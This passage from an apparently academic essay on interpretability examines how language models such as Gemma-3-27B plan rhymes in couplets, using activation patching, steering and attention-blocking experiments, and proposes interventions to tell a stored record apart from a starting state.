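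In cases where the models had originally rhymed every time, suppressing the near-end features throughout the second line reduced rhyming to below 20 percent in all but the smallest model. Amplifying the same features near the beginning of the line made those larger models produce a rhyme more than two tokens early. The models seem to perform a lookup when the line is about to end.

Ma and Rui used activation patching to find out which position the rhyme depends on. They ran a model on two first lines, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied the residual stream at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. They counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, copying at the last word worked in the lower layers but stopped working around layer 30. Copying at the newline began to work at about the same depth and worked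 best at layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63 percent of samples. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the word to the newline.

No other model they tested showed a handoff. The table gives the percentage of second lines that ended with the other rhyme when they copied all layers at once. Each figure comes from 100 samples, 20 for each of five prompt pairs.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
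|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Ma and Rui didn't test, also has an active newline. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes by steering at a single token, and this worked well at the newline in that model. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models they studied.

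Ma and Rui traced the newline activity in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these put at least 95 percent of the newline's attention on the last word. When Ma and Rui copied only what the five heads had carried from the last word to the newline, the rhyme changed in 57 percent of samples, nearly as often as when they copied the entire residual stream at the best layer. Much less is known about what happens to the rhyme after it reaches the newline. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model uses this activity in normal generation or responds to it only when somebody inserts it.

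At the end of the first line, most of these models represent a sound rather than a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models between "night" and "light" as the last word of the second line. This shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between rhyme sounds did. And a representation of "-ight" at the word "fright" itself is hardly a plan, because a model needs that information to rhyme at all, even if it doesn't choose the rhyming word in advance.

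### How much the prompt tells about later words

Rhyme is a special case, since one sound from the first line settles part of the last word. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, asked more generally how much a model's activity during the prompt tells us about its later decisions. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks and compressed all the activity below the last layer into one of a limited set of codes. They did the same for the last-layer vector behind each generated token, and then measured the mutual information between the two codes:

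I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the prompt's code doesn't help predict the later one, and it grows as the codes become better predictors of each other. Its size also depends on how the researchers built the codes, so they compared values only within a task.

In one task, the models continued strings from an artificial grammar. Ten tokens after the first generated one, the mutual information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a network in random order, and the model had to write out a path of four or six nodes from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The model's activity on the prompt remained informative about later nodes. For four-node paths, it was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest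 that the models may work backward from the goal.

The grammar result fits the claim of Jaca and colleagues that the model works out the distant future as it writes, but the path-finding result doesn't fit it well. But the two tasks differ in how much the prompt determines. A list of connections leaves only a few correct paths, while a grammar allows many continuations, which each chosen token narrows. The mutual information could therefore remain high in path-finding even if the network computed each node only when it got there.

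The model's activity on the prompt also contained information about paths the model never wrote. Each network had two correct paths and one decoy. In the four-node task, the activity of a model trained in the usual way shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it didn't take as with the decoy. In the six-node task, the ratio was 1.45. A researcher could decode a continuation that the model didn't produce, as with "habit" in Claude's rhyme.

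### Three readings of a decoded plan

So when a probe finds "night" at the newline, there are three possibilities.

The rhyme information at the newline may be an **unused by-product**. The newline attends to "fright" for some other reason, information about the rhyme comes along, and nothing later depends on it. This seems to happen in the larger Qwen and Llama models, where Ma and Rui could decode the rhyme at the newline but couldn't change it. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they asked models to introduce an animal in the next sentence of a short story. For several models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. But when they replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, that animal appeared in less than 10 percent of cases. Other tokens may have held the same information, but the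 activity that the probe decoded clearly didn't control which animal appeared.

The plan may be a **starting state**. In that case, it influences the first words of the second line and the keys and values stored with them. Those words and entries lead to the next ones, and eventually to "night", without the network attending to the newline again.

The planned word may instead be a **stored record**. The newline's entries stay unchanged, and attention reads them whenever the rhyme is relevant, perhaps at every word or only at the end.

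### Four interventions on one couplet

The two readings can be compared on a model that, without intervention, follows "She felt a sudden sense of fright," with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Suppose that when the first line ends in "fear", the same model writes "and hoped that someone would appear", a line that one of Ma and Rui's patched runs produced. The site is the part of the first line's end that we suspect holds the plan. The table shows how each reading predicts the second line will end after each intervention.

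| Intervention | Unused by-product | Starting state | Stored record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the site with the one from the "fear" run before the line begins | "night" | "appear" | "appear" |
| Block attention to the site once the network has processed "and" | "night" | "night" | a rhyme only by chance |
| Replace the site after "and hoped that dawn would" | "night" | "night" | a rhyme with "fear", such as "soon appear" |
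| Keep the site, but replace the words written so far with "and hoped that someone would" and their entries from the "fear" run | depends on where the rhyme really comes from | "appear" | a rhyme with "fright", such as "bring light" |

These are the pure cases, but a real model could give mixed results. Changing its activity could also produce nonsense, which wouldn't support any of the readings.

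Altering the plan before the first word of the second line can test whether the plan is merely a by-product, but it can't distinguish a starting state from a stored record, because both would lead to the same outcome. Lindsey and colleagues, Ma and Rui, and Maar and colleagues all used this intervention, and their successes show that some models use the activity at the end of the first line. The intermediate words also changed, but those changes don't show how the models use that activity, because a model could read a stored record at each of those words.

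Blocking attention to the site only after the first word is more informative. The network processes "and" normally, so information about the plan can pass to that position, but no position from "hoped" onward can attend to the site. If the plan has already passed to "and", the rhyme should survive.

Maar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Gemma-3-27B. When they blocked attention to both the last word of the first line and the newline, the model rhymed poorly. When they blocked only one, it still planned well, although its second lines led up to the rhyme best with neither blocked. Since the model could rhyme without attending to the last word, information about that word must have reached the newline before the block took effect, so the block presumably applied only to the second line.

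But the attention block seems to have covered the entire second line, including the first word. On the starting-state reading, at least one word in that line has to get the plan by attending to the end of the first line, because the plan could otherwise affect the line only through the choice of "and" over some other token. Blocking attention from the first word onward prevents this, so we would expect rhyming to fail on both readings. The experiment shows that the rhyme needs attention to the end of the first line, but it doesn't show when that attention is needed.

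Hanna and Ameisen blocked attention more selectively. They found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line dropped most when they suppressed the near-end features, then redirected those heads' attention to the marker at the start of the text. Rhyming fell far below its original 100 percent, though not as far as when they suppressed the features themselves. If these heads act mostly near the end of the line, as the rest of the study suggests, the drop favors a stored record. But the researchers redirected the heads throughout the line, so the drop could also come from the redirection during the first few words.

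In a version of this test that starts after "and", the model might already have stored a copy of the plan at that word and could later read it directly at "the". The rhyme would then survive the block only because the record had moved by one position. To rule this out, we could let each word attend only to the two or three words before it, so that the plan would have to keep moving. Each move takes the plan up at least one layer. In Gemma-3-27B, a plan at layer 33 of the newline has 29 layers left, which is enough for a line of eight words.

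Altering the site halfway through the line is like turning a thermostat's dial after the heater has started. The software would store the keys and values for "and hoped that dawn would" as usual, then replace only the site's keys and values. If the line now ends in "soon appear", the network must have used the site's keys and values after that point.

The closest existing evidence comes from Gemma-2-9B, which Maar and colleagues steered at the newline after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". The second line began "And stood for years, enduring". At that point, the first token of "sun and rain" scored 2.6 below that of "every trick" without steering and 5.48 above it with steering. Maar and colleagues then repeated the unsteered run, replacing only the output of two attention heads at the current word with those heads' output from the steered run. The first token of "sun and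 rain" now scored 4.61 above, which is 89 percent of the steering effect. In three other couplets, the same two heads accounted for 59, 93 and 66 percent of the effect.

At every word of the second line, these two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline. They influence the choice of word at some points, mostly toward the end of the line. So in the middle of the line, most of the effect of steering came directly from the first line. If the plan were a starting state, that effect should have come from the entries for "And stood for years". This is the strongest evidence so far that a planned rhyme works as a stored record.

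Still, the evidence comes from four couplets in one model, at points where the researchers already knew that steering made a large difference. The heads' output also came from a run that was steered from the start of the line, so earlier words could have affected the heads' queries, although not which positions they read from. Replacing the site's cached entries only after "years" would remove this doubt.

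**Replacing the words already written** tests whether those words carry the plan. Both the new words and their keys and values have to come from the "fear" run. If the network processed the new words normally, each one could attend to the site and pick up the plan again, so the rhyme would return to "-ight" on either reading.

Hanna and Ameisen had each model write the second line of a couplet twice, once normally and once while they steered it toward a different rhyme. They then removed the last word from both versions and had the model supply a new one. When they steered the model again, it produced the new rhyme about as often after the normally written words as after those written under steering. When they stopped steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time, even after words it had written under steering. The end of the first line therefore affected the final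 word much more than the words in between did.

This is evidence against the idea that the words themselves carry the rhyme forward, but not against the idea that their keys and values do, because the network recomputed these each time, with or without steering. Steering changed the intermediate words in the larger models, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen therefore conclude that the Qwen-3 models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

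Maar and colleagues found that the second line's earlier words do carry some information about its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what was left. In all 23 models, the new last word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. The two results are compatible, because words such as "and hoped that dawn would end the" can make "night" more likely when the first line is missing and still add little when it is present.

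The effect of a replaced word also varies between models. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, even the best models gave the expected noun only 30 to 40 percent of the time. In sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", the small models gave the correct number whichever verb they were given. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often adapted the number to the verb, and tended to write "1" after "is" even when this was wrong. In a similar test by Maar and colleagues, however, Gemma-3-27B never wrote "1" after a forced "is" when the answer was 3, although steering the question mark sometimes produced both "is" and "1".

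One result from Ma and Rui is relevant to keys and values. In the prompts they print, the "fright" and "fear" versions share the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Copying the activity in all layers at any single position after the newline never changed the rhyme in any model. If the activity at "and" had carried the plan and the rest of the line had depended on it, copying that activity from the "fear" run should have had some effect. But they changed only one position at a time, so the other words could have compensated, and three words into the line may be too early.

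The first intervention is well established, but studies have only approximated the other three. None of the studies of open models described here lets the second line begin normally and then blocks attention to the end of the first. None edits the site in the cache halfway through the second line, or replaces the cache entries for that line's words together while keeping the site. All three are feasible with open models because they only require changing stored numbers or the attention mask.

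### A record is also part of the state

A stored rhyme is part of the complete state from which the second line develops, so a defender of the initial-condition account could object that it can be both a record and part of a starting state. But the same is true of stored information in any transformer, and it does not settle the fifth criterion, which is whether the system reads its starting state again after leaving it.

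The objection is more interesting if it means that a model can use a plan in both ways. It might take up the plan early, which leads it to write about "dawn", and also read "-ight" from the newline before the last word. We can measure how much each route contributes with the last two interventions. Let p(s, w) be the probability that the second line ends in a rhyme for "fear", where s is the run that supplied the site and w the run that supplied the second line's words so far, with their keys and values. In the ideal case:

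p(fright, fright) = 0 and p(fear, fear) = 1

For a pure starting state, p(fear, fright) is 0 and p(fright, fear) is 1. For a pure record, the values are reversed. If p(fear, fright) were 0.7 and p(fright, fear) were 0.2, most of the influence would come from consulting the first line, but the words and their entries would also contribute.

To separate the effect of the words from that of their keys and values, we could first compare runs whose second lines begin with the same words, as in Ma and Rui's prompts. Any effect of w would then have to come from the keys and values. Repeating the measurement after each word would show when the line stops depending on the newline, if it ever does. The most informative measurements would come early in the line, because after "and hoped that dawn would end the", even a model that uses the stored record may have no good way to rhyme with "fear".
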